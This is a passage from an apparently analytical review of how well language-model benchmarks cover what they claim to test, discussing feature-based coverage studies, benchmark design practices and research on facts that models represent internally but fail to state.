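Most concepts have low coverage and a few have very high coverage, but high coverage doesn't mean that a benchmark tests a subject thoroughly. Many of the top concepts concern sports news, for example "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". This is probably because Vectara asks models to summarise news articles. Those items test whether a summary is faithful to the article, not whether the model knows about football. Another top concept is "New conversation or topic segment boundary marker", presumably because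 each item starts a new conversation.

The researchers found 314 concepts missing from the whole suite. They report this as 1% of concepts, although it is 0.7% of the roughly 45,000 labeled concepts and 0.5% of the full dictionary. Many of the missing concepts describe how an assistant talks about itself and its task, such as explaining its limitations or why it needs more information. Others are legal, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements".

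The low total depends on a lenient standard. A concept's coverage for the suite is its average over the ten benchmarks, and it counts as missing only if that average is below 0.0067. A concept with a coverage of 0.07 in one benchmark and zero in the other nine would count as tested, even though its only appearance was at 7% of the average concept's level, perhaps in a few passing mentions. The 314 missing concepts are those that hardly appear in the suite, and many more may appear without being tested in any useful sense.

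Some concepts about assistants may only seem to be missing in the ten-benchmark analysis, because its activations come from the benchmark items, which are mostly questions and passages. A feature for an assistant explaining its limits might be active mainly on the assistant's own replies, so it could seem to be missing even if the model often gave such explanations during the test. The analysis of Chatbot Arena partly addresses this because it included the replies, and a concept about rejecting inappropriate requests still had some of the lowest coverage. That makes the neglect of refusals more credible, at least for these data. We would also expect the main suite to neglect refusals, since none of its ten benchmarks is designed to test them, although other tests, such as garak's, are.

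The lists for other models show how far a feature can differ from its label. Measured with Gemma's features, the suite lacked "phrases related to coding or programming syntax", which is plausible because none of its ten benchmarks tests programming. But with the features of DeepSeek's version of Llama, the missing concepts included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry". The suite contains MATH, which has a section on precalculus, so this result doesn't show that the suite omits trigonometry. The feature may respond to the long worked solutions that this model writes, or to some narrower pattern that the label describes badly.

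### Omissions in SWE-Bench and MMLU

The researchers could check their results more directly on two benchmarks analysed with Qwen3-4B. In one, SWE-Bench, a model must fix real problems reported in twelve open-source Python projects, and the repaired code must pass the projects' tests. The benchmark's best-covered concepts included web development, data plots and code testing. This fits the projects, which include Django (for building websites), Matplotlib (for drawing graphs) and pytest (for testing code). Compilation and computer security were among the least-covered concepts, and none of the twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool.

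This is good evidence that the coverage scores can identify a real omission, because the list of projects is independent of the features. Someone who treats a high SWE-Bench score as a sign of general programming skill is assuming skill in at least two large areas that the benchmark barely samples. Reading the list of twelve projects would have shown the same gaps, but many benchmarks have no such list.

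For MMLU, the researchers looked for pairs of concepts that rarely occur together. One pair, "Historical events and organizations" and "Saudi Arabia/Middle East", suggested the Arab Spring to them. The other, "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict", suggested the Cuban Missile Crisis. They then searched MMLU for keywords, read through the results, and found no questions on either event.

The search establishes both omissions, but the features contributed less here than for SWE-Bench. The Qwen feature IDs go above 159,000, so there are more than 12 billion possible pairs, and nearly all of them must be rare or absent in any benchmark. The researchers had to pick out two pairs that suggested a famous event. A historian could have found the same omissions, and probably others, by searching for major events from a list.

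It is also unclear how much these two omissions matter. MMLU samples historical knowledge, and no sample can include every important event. A model that answers questions on other Cold War crises well probably knows about the Cuban Missile Crisis too, so leaving it out does little harm to the general score. SWE-Bench's omission of security is more serious, because finding a vulnerability may require skills that repairing a plotting library does not, and a general score can be misleading when it leaves out a whole skill.

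### Which missing concepts are relevant?

To separate harmless omissions from real gaps, Bohacek and colleagues had Gemini judge every labelled concept against twelve benchmarks, the ten in the main suite and two others. They sent the labels in groups of 20, together with definitions of all the benchmarks, and asked for a yes or no for each pairing. A concept was relevant if activating it "would plausibly help or hurt accuracy". These are some of the percentages that Gemini marked as relevant:

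| Benchmark | Llama concepts | Gemma concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| AGIEval | 33.0% | 48.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 53.1% |
| SWE-Bench | 29.4% | 32.0% |
| MATH | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| GSM8K | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| WinoGrande | 4.9% | 8.2% |

Some of the 30% of concepts that are missing may not be relevant to the benchmarks. WinoGrande, for example, could miss 95% of the Llama concepts without leaving out any that Gemini labeled relevant. The main coverage results don't show how many concepts are both relevant and missing, which is the number that matters, because the researchers calculated coverage over the full dictionary. They released the relevance labels so that others can repeat the analysis on the relevant concepts alone.

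Gemini ranked the twelve benchmarks in nearly the same order for both dictionaries, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The researchers infer that relevance depends on the benchmark rather than on the SAE. That seems right for the order but not for the percentages, since the share for Natural Questions rises from 31% to 53% when the labels come from Gemma. The agreement shows that Gemini is consistent, but its ratings could still be wrong. If it misjudged what a benchmark is for, it would probably make the same mistake with both sets of labels.

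Gemini's judgement could be wrong because it relied on labels that may mislead and applied a criterion broader than what a benchmark ought to test. A feature for confusing punctuation might well hurt accuracy on GSM8K, but GSM8K is not incomplete without such punctuation. Bohacek and colleagues do not report how often people agree with Gemini's verdicts, though they did use their web application to check the examples of missing concepts they present.

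Gemini picked out those examples as "absolutely critical" to the benchmark, but some are more convincing than others. AGIEval, which draws on admission and professional exams, lacked "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". This is a serious gap if the label is accurate, but exam questions often require people to assess evidence without mentioning it. LogicBench lacked "Mathematical and logical concepts across multiple languages". Its questions are in English, so this is a gap only if its designers meant to test logic in other languages.

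### Redundancy and overlap

Benchmarks can also include many items that test the same thing. The feature footprints in *Qwen-Scope* are a way to detect this without deciding which concepts are relevant.

The Qwen team checked its estimate of redundancy by comparing the ranking of models on a sample of items with their ranking on the whole benchmark. It measured the agreement with Kendall's tau ($\tau$), which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings is $(\tau+1)/2$. The team's 26 checkpoints form 325 pairs, so a sample with a $\tau$ of 0.9 would put about 309 of them in the same order as the whole benchmark. The team averaged the expected $\tau$ over every sample size to get the benchmark's redundancy.

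This check works for ranking models with fewer questions, but it can miss items that reveal gaps. Suppose that all 26 checkpoints fail every question on time zones. A developer could delete those questions without changing any model's rank, even though they reveal a weakness that all the models share. The team warns that redundancy is not a sign of poor quality. Repeated items reduce the effect of chance on a score and can ensure that a benchmark covers one field well.

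Benchmarks overlapped in expected ways. Three programming benchmarks formed a close cluster, and two broad knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, each covered between 56% and 68% of the features of TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems. Judging by the figures for GSM8K and MATH, MATH's footprint is about six times as large as GSM8K's. To compare overlap with model scores, the team needed a measure that is the same whichever benchmark comes first, so it divided the number of shared features by the size of the smaller footprint. The team also had to control for models' general ability. Scores on GSM8K, for example, rose and fell with scores on many benchmarks that shared few of its features.

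The team suggests adding benchmarks that overlap little with an existing suite, because they probably test something new. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but an unusual format or language could also cause low overlap. A feature's absence from a footprint is even weaker evidence of a gap. The SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features at each token, and the footprint uses only the last token of each item, so it may miss a subject that appears early in a long question. Competency Gaps uses every token, so it is less likely to miss such a subject.

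### How researchers choose benchmark items

The review by Bean and colleagues suggests some reasons for these gaps, which neither feature method explains. It examined how researchers define, sample and score what they test, starting with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened them down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the final 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

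About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". If people don't agree on what harmlessness includes, they can't easily say what a test of it leaves out. About 61% of the papers treated their target as a combination of several abilities, which Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately.

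The choice of items is probably a more common source of gaps. Nearly 43% of benchmarks reused at least some data from earlier benchmarks, so anything missing from the old data can also be missing from the new test. In 12% of cases, the benchmark used only data that happened to be easily available. Only 17% used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks, which is the simplest protection against leaving out part of that range by accident.

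Many of the tasks were also artificial. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 41% used at least some constructed ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Just over half of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

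These percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged a moderate 0.52, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that some of the questions required difficult judgements. The review also excludes everything published after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It describes academic habits well, but a developer's current internal tests may be better or worse.

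### Benchmarks and real work

Another way to decide which omissions matter is to compare benchmarks with the uses people have for AI. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did this for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks step by step in an environment such as a web browser. They collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They built two lists from O*NET, a US government database of occupations: one of work domains, with 23 job families at the top level, and one of skills, with 41 at the finest level. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to the two lists. On 90 tasks that people checked by hand, agreement was about 90%.

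| Benchmark | Tasks | Domain coverage | Skill coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| ColBench | 20,020 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| SWE-Bench | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

A benchmark with many tasks can still cover few skills. WebShop has more than 12,000 shopping tasks and covers very few, while GDPval, which OpenAI built from professional tasks, has 220 tasks and covers more skills than any other benchmark in the study. The domain percentages are consistent with a count of job families, since 56.5% is 13 of the 23. On that count, one bookkeeping task would be enough to cover all of business and finance. The Llama result is lenient in the same way, because one weak appearance could keep a concept from being counted as missing.

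Agent benchmarks concentrate on the computer and mathematical domain, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%. The researchers estimate that 88% of management tasks, 71% of architecture and engineering tasks, and 70% of legal tasks are digital, so the need for physical labour does not explain these small shares. They consider convenience a better explanation, since benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to state and whose results a program can check.

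The skills tested are similarly unbalanced. The examples concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and very few involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. Many tasks are also simpler than the work they represent, and 27% require only one skill. But employment is a debatable standard for deciding what to test. Software can be useful in many other fields, so it may make sense to test programming more than its share of jobs would suggest.

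In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) compared benchmarks with everyday uses of AI. They took work tasks from a survey of over 18,000 Danish workers and grouped them into six uses: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. They checked these groups against a dataset of more than four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude, in which the 100 most common tasks made up just over half of all use. Among the benchmarks that leading developers report, they found suitable ones for only four of the six uses. They also looked for measures of how much time or effort a model saves, which benchmarks often overlook.

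Their standard is also biased. The Danish tasks were ones on which ChatGPT already promised large time savings, and the prompts came from people who had chosen to use Claude. Both sources would therefore under-represent work that models did badly or that nobody had thought of giving them. A benchmark that matched this pattern of use perfectly could still miss important weaknesses.

Comparisons within one subject can be more precise. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with questions people had asked language models, classifying both by topic, purpose and the form of answer required. The benchmarks focused on science and looking up facts, whereas users more often wanted practical knowledge and structured explanations. Comparing topics alone would have missed part of this difference, because a benchmark can cover the right subject with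 the wrong kind of question.

Newer benchmarks are beginning to fill some of these gaps. *JobBench* (2026) describes PRBench, which tests legal and financial reasoning using marking criteria written by experts, and the Remote Labor Index, which scores complete freelance-style projects. *JobBench* itself selects tasks that workers say they would most like to hand over to an AI system. The most urgent gap by this standard can differ from the most urgent by economic value, because the first task a worker would delegate may be tedious but worth little money.

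### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

The feature analyses and the studies of work found some of the same omissions, although they used different benchmarks and methods. In the Llama analysis, the missing concepts included an assistant explaining why it needs more information. Wang and colleagues found little testing of interaction with others, and Miller and Tang argue that evaluations neglect the back-and-forth people use to clarify a request. Benchmarks usually pose a single question with a fixed answer, which leaves little room for such exchanges, so the gap probably results from their format as well as their choice of subjects.

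Legal work is rare in the agent benchmarks, and regulatory compliance was missing from the Llama suite. The suite does contain some law, though, since legal reasoning in multiple-choice questions was one of Llama's best-performing concepts. A job family called "legal" would combine exam questions about legal arguments with the work of deciding which rules a business must follow. The features separate the two, and they can make such distinctions without anyone listing them beforehand.

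Features cannot reveal a need that the model does not represent, which a survey of workers' tasks could identify. Features also provide little evidence about whether a task is realistic or its scoring is fair, which reviewers can judge by reading the benchmark. A survey of legal work can show that tests of compliance requirements are missing, but only evidence from inside the model can support the claim that the model represents those requirements.

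## Do models hold facts that they fail to state?

It is easier to show that a model represents a simple fact it fails to use, such as who wrote a book, because the answer is short and easy to mark. When a model names the wrong author, it may lack the right name, or it may contain the name but not produce it. In the second case, the error would be an unapplied representation. Researchers first tried to tell these cases apart by reading activations, and later by changing how they ask the question.

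### Choosing among a model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. They used four versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes worked best on activations at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, such a probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 for one version of Mistral, while the best measure based on output probabilities reached 0.75.

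The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on trivia, mathematics and questions about whom a pronoun refers to. The largest gains, 30 to 40 points in some cases, came on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer across the samples. The activations could therefore indicate which answer was right even when the model mostly gave wrong ones.

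Part of those large gains comes from how the researchers grouped the questions. When a model's usual answer is wrong, choosing a different one can hardly lower accuracy. The rise in overall accuracy does not have this problem. But a probe trained on one task rarely did better than the output probabilities on another task, unless the two were similar, such as two sets of factual questions.

A probe that identifies wrong answers may only be detecting the model's uncertainty. To show that the model contains a particular fact, the probe has to score the right answer higher than the wrong alternatives for the same question.

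### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built this comparison into a definition of knowledge. For a question $q$, take the set $A$ of correct answers and the set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and give every answer a score $S$ using information from the model. The model's knowledge, relative to that way of scoring, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

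$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big].$$

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*. Two candidate answers are right, "Mary Shelley" and "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", and three are wrong, "Bram Stoker", "Percy Shelley" and "Lord Byron". Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. A scorer that ranks five of them correctly gets a $K$ of 0.83, and one that ranks three correctly gets 0.50. $K$ is the AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of a half.

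An external scorer may use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, while an internal scorer may also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal scorer achieves a higher average $K$ than every external scorer, by a statistically significant margin. If the 0.83 came from a probe and the 0.50 from the best external scorer, the relative gap would be 67%.

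The first of three external scorers was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. The third was the probability that the model would say yes when shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct. The internal scorer was a linear probe trained on 2,000 separate questions that the model had answered correctly, so that it would learn to tell true answers from false ones, not just easy questions from difficult ones.

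One of the paper's examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the length-adjusted probability ranked two, and the model's own verdicts ranked five. The probe ranked all eight correctly, although it scored "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group", at 0.080 against 0.065.

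The full study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the reference answer if the model had not produced it, and had another language model mark every answer.

The probe beat all three external scorers for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because the model was fairly good at judging proposed answers. Much of what Llama fails to generate is therefore not hidden in this sense, since a user can elicit it by showing Llama the right answer and asking whether it is correct.

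The size of the gap depends on which scorers researchers try, since a better probe would widen it and a better prompt would narrow it. Strictly, the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external scorer, which no experiment can establish.

The most striking result concerns answers that the models never gave. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, which is about a sixth of those where every sample had failed. Chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 different wrong answers, for instance, a random ordering would put the true one first only 2% of the time. Under slightly stricter conditions the figure was 7.2%. (Whether a probe reads the model's own knowledge or partly supplies its own is a further question.)

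This limits how much repeated sampling can help. When the models took the most probable token at each step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the true answer wherever it was missing from the samples raised it to 32.0%. Most of the possible improvement was out of reach because the models almost never produced the answers the probe would have chosen.

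### Facts that models encode but do not recall

Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in a single wording, and the models answered without reasoning first. Another prompt might have brought out some of the missing answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility through behaviour alone, so it could include models whose activations outsiders cannot read. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

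For example, according to the Wikipedia article on the Scottish band Love and Money, three former members of the band Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two tasks test whether a model encodes this fact. Both give the model the article's text leading up to Paterson's name. In the first, the model completes the unfinished sentence. In the second, a question asking for the bassist's name replaces that sentence. Because the text resembles what the model probably processed in training, a correct answer suggests that the model has stored the fact.

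Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without the article. Two direct questions, in different wordings, ask for the bassist. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with members of Friends Again. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known if it passes all four knowledge questions. They tested knowledge with and without thinking, meaning any intermediate text a model writes before its answer. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts.

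These results sort every fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
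| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall about 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 about 34%. GPT-5.2, a later release, encoded 92% and directly recalled 57%, both lower than GPT-5. Missing facts explain only a small part of these models' failures.

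Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve recall. They base this on recall failures becoming more common as Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. But a model that stores more facts has more facts it can fail to recall. In this family, size improved both storage and recall, with direct recall rising from about 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model to about 47% in the largest.

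### Does the pass rule create the gap?

The two standards are very different, since encoding requires one success in two tasks and knowledge requires four in four. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model passed each of the six tasks 90% of the time and that the results were independent. The rates of encoding and knowledge would be

$$1-(1-0.9)^2 = 0.99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

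The results in the example look much like those for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although none of its tasks is harder than any other. The difference between the two percentages is therefore a poor measure of how much harder it is for a model to recall a fact than to reproduce it in context.

In the published results, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. By a rough calculation, it would have passed all four for 61% if success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other. It actually passed all four for about 65%, so it often failed the direct and reverse questions on different facts, and requiring both directions lowered its score considerably.

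The same results allow a fairer estimate of the failures. GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 83% of the facts it encoded, so on each wording taken alone it failed for at most 17% of them. That is about half of the 35% that failed under the four-question rule. The gap is still real, but "cannot recall a third of the facts" means that the model failed at least one of four questions on a third of the facts.

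The high encoding rates do not depend much on the pass threshold. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of 0.99, which required every markable answer to an encoding task to be right, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. Models might guess some answers from the article's text, although the researchers chose facts that the text should not give away. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the text does not make the answers obvious to a small model, but a stronger model might infer a few more.

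They also compared the two wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences, so neither wording was harder on average. But a model could still pass one wording and fail the other for the same fact, so inconsistency between wordings could contribute to the failures.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of five points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. The researchers infer that popularity matters mainly for recall.

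The pass rule exaggerates this contrast too. If rarity lowered the chance of passing each task from 95% to 90%, and results were again independent, encoding would fall by less than one percentage point and knowledge by about 16. The high encoding rate for rare facts is more informative than the contrast. Earlier researchers usually attributed failures on obscure facts to a lack of storage capacity, but that can explain only a small share of this model's failures on these Wikipedia facts.

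Another known weakness is the "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues described in 2024. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A. In WikiProfile, nearly all the models, including GPT-5, did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Looking only at encoded facts might favour the direct questions, because they share their answers with the encoding tasks, but the difference remained when the researchers included all the facts.

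The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared in multiple-choice form. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The pass rule cannot explain this, because a model had to pass both wordings regardless of direction or format. The reverse questions also cannot simply be worse questions, because the models could pick out the right answer when it was among the options.

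Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models have learned the association in both directions. A weaker explanation would also fit, in which a model finds "Love and Money" among the options and uses the direct association to check who the band's bassist was. The result supports the claim that the model contains the fact and fails to produce it, but the model may have no stored link from Paterson to the band.

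### Recall with thinking

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. The test supplies no new information at this stage and keeps the same strict pass rule, so the recovered facts, or the material for working them out, must already have been in the model. This recovery is better evidence of unapplied representations than the raw difference between encoding and recall.

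Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from nine points to two.

Writing more text may help with a question that needs no calculation by making the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. If so, models should give at least one correct answer more often without becoming more consistent. But the models trained to think did become more consistent. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, gave at least one correct answer to more questions but answered fewer questions correctly on nearly every attempt. More varied guessing is therefore a plausible explanation for Gemma's results.

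A model might also deduce the answer. For example, it could infer that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk because the band came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for new bands. Calderon and colleagues think recall is more likely, because thinking recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that models had not encoded, and because the questions need no chain of reasoning. The first reason is weaker than it seems, because a fact that fails both encoding tasks is probably more obscure, and the model may also lack the related facts it would need to deduce it. The researchers acknowledge that their result does not rule out deduction.

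Thinking also takes more computation, and it made models fail to recall some facts that they had recalled without it. The profiles still count these facts as direct recall, so adding up the known facts in the table slightly overstates what a model can answer with thinking on.

### Supplying the first token

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave language models a similar cue by starting the model's reply with the first token of the reference answer and letting the model continue. They left out one-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

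The study covers 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. This is many more open models than the probe studies covered, although it doesn't include the strongest current ones. On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For all but the three weakest models, the share was between 40% and 50%, regardless of size. Accuracy also rose in all seven languages of another test, but the gains were small in Russian, probably because the first token in Russian is often a single letter.

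Random first tokens lowered accuracy, so the improvement did not come merely from starting the reply for the model. But the correct first token also reveals part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P may guess Paris without remembering the fact. A corrected error therefore does not prove that the model contained the answer.

Sok and colleagues first checked whether the models could reach the same answers without a cue. They had each model reason through each question 16 times and counted a success if any answer was right. For Llama 3.1 8B, this solved 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62% and 47%. The errors solved by repeated attempts and those corrected by the cue therefore overlap somewhat more than they would if the two were unrelated.

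They describe this test as Calderon and colleagues' criterion for encoded facts, but Calderon and colleagues test encoding with the model's thinking turned off and require a majority of correct answers. One success in 16 attempts is a much weaker standard, which a model could sometimes meet by guessing.

A second experiment is more convincing because it controls for the information in the cue. The researchers paired questions that called for the same type of answer and whose correct first tokens were not among the model's likely choices. They tested each question with its own correct first token and, separately, with its partner's, which was wrong for it. They compared cases where the model had originally given the two tokens similar probabilities. If the cue only narrowed down the possible answers, the model should continue after either token with about equal confidence.

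The four models tested continued more confidently after the correct token than after the incorrect one for 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a model always favoured the correct token when it had relevant information and otherwise favoured either one at random, 60% would mean that it had such information for a fifth of the questions, and 67% for a third. The information need not be the whole fact. A model that only associated the 1900 Olympics with France might continue more confidently after "P" for Paris than after "L" for London.

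The models could rarely find the correct start of an answer themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried 36 possible first characters for each answer and used the model's own scores to choose among the results. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but accuracy improved only about as much as with beam search, a standard method that extends several partial answers at once. The model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the correct one. For many of these errors, the evidence fits a partial representation of the fact at least as well as a complete one that the model fails to state.

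## Why does a model fail at tasks whose relevant information it represents?

Failures on simple facts are fairly easy to interpret because each question has a short answer. Most of the model gaps in Competency Gaps involve broader concepts, such as polite refusal or addition. Its scores don't show whether the model represents such a concept only partially or fails to apply it.

### The concepts on which Llama scored worst

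Bohacek and colleagues ranked the concepts in Llama 3.1 8B's dictionary by the model's performance on them across ten main benchmarks. One of the lowest-ranked concepts was labelled "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". Others concerned professional boundaries, historical dates, cooking times, the addition sign, and code that checks for palindromes. The highest-ranked concepts included stepping through sequences in a program and an assistant expressing its commitment to help. The researchers interpret this contrast as a bias towards agreeable behaviour, and think training models to follow instructions is partly responsible.

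The scores are weak evidence for that reading. The low score for polite rejection means that Llama did poorly on the items where this feature was active, whatever those items asked. It probably doesn't mean that Llama refused badly, since the ten benchmarks don't set out to test refusals. The score for the addition sign has a similar problem. Plus signs are common in competition mathematics, which MATH tests, and Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can score badly just because it is active on the hardest items. A model that added perfectly could still get a low score for the addition sign if most of the plus signs were in difficult algebra problems.

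Even if a low score reflects a real weakness, either form of model gap could explain it. Llama processes text as tokens instead of letters, so its vector for "racecar" may not fully specify the word's letters and their order, which would be a partial representation. Or the letters may be readable from its activations while the answer depends on something else, which would be an unapplied representation. To tell these apart, researchers have to examine what the model represents on the items it gets wrong.

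### Knowledge and prediction in multiple-choice questions

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared the two directly. They trained a pair of probes on the activations at the last token before the model gives its answer. The knowledge probe learned to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the option that the model would choose. These are the percentages of questions that the models and the knowledge probes answered correctly:

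| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe on Qwen | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 76.3 |
| BBQ, questions on age | 83.2 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 89.1 |
| BBH, algorithmic tasks | 51.0 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| GSM8K, multiple choice | 47.8 | 50.3 | 32.6 | 36.6 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 65.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 90.9 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

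The probe's advantage is large on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on BBQ, but it almost disappears on the science questions. Qwen missed 41.2% of the TruthfulQA questions, and the probe's accuracy was 21.3 percentage points higher, so the probe must have been right on at least half of the questions that Qwen got wrong.

Each probe's weights define a small subspace of the activations, with one axis per answer option. In the middle layers, the knowledge and prediction subspaces are about 60° to 80° apart. In the late layers the angle approaches 90°, close to the 88.7° the researchers measured for random subspaces. They conclude that the model carries the two signals along separate routes.

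Their method KAPPA tries to connect the two. Let $k$ be the list of scores that the knowledge probe gives to the options and $p$ the list from the prediction probe. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the activation vector $h$ that turns the prediction scores into the knowledge scores:

$$h' = h + W_{\mathrm{pred}}\,(W_{\mathrm{pred}}^{\top}W_{\mathrm{pred}})^{-1}(k-p),$$

where the columns of $W_{\mathrm{pred}}$ are the prediction probe's weights for each option. Suppose the prediction scores for options A and B are 2.0 and 0.5, while the knowledge scores are 0.3 and 1.8. After the change, the prediction probe reads 0.3 and 1.8, so the model should now lean towards B. Nothing outside the prediction subspace changes at that layer.

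On TruthfulQA, KAPPA raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen improved only from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe reached 80.1%. When Qwen had to write an answer instead of choosing one, its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. The information the probe reads can therefore influence the answer, but most of the gap between Qwen and its probe remained.

The word "knowledge" may be too strong for some of these results. About half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the correct answer, because the text doesn't give enough information to answer them. Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. The probe was trained on the correct answers, so it could have learned how often "undetermined" is correct. KAPPA would then pass that frequency on to the model, along with whatever the model already represented.

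### Detecting a false premise without acting on it

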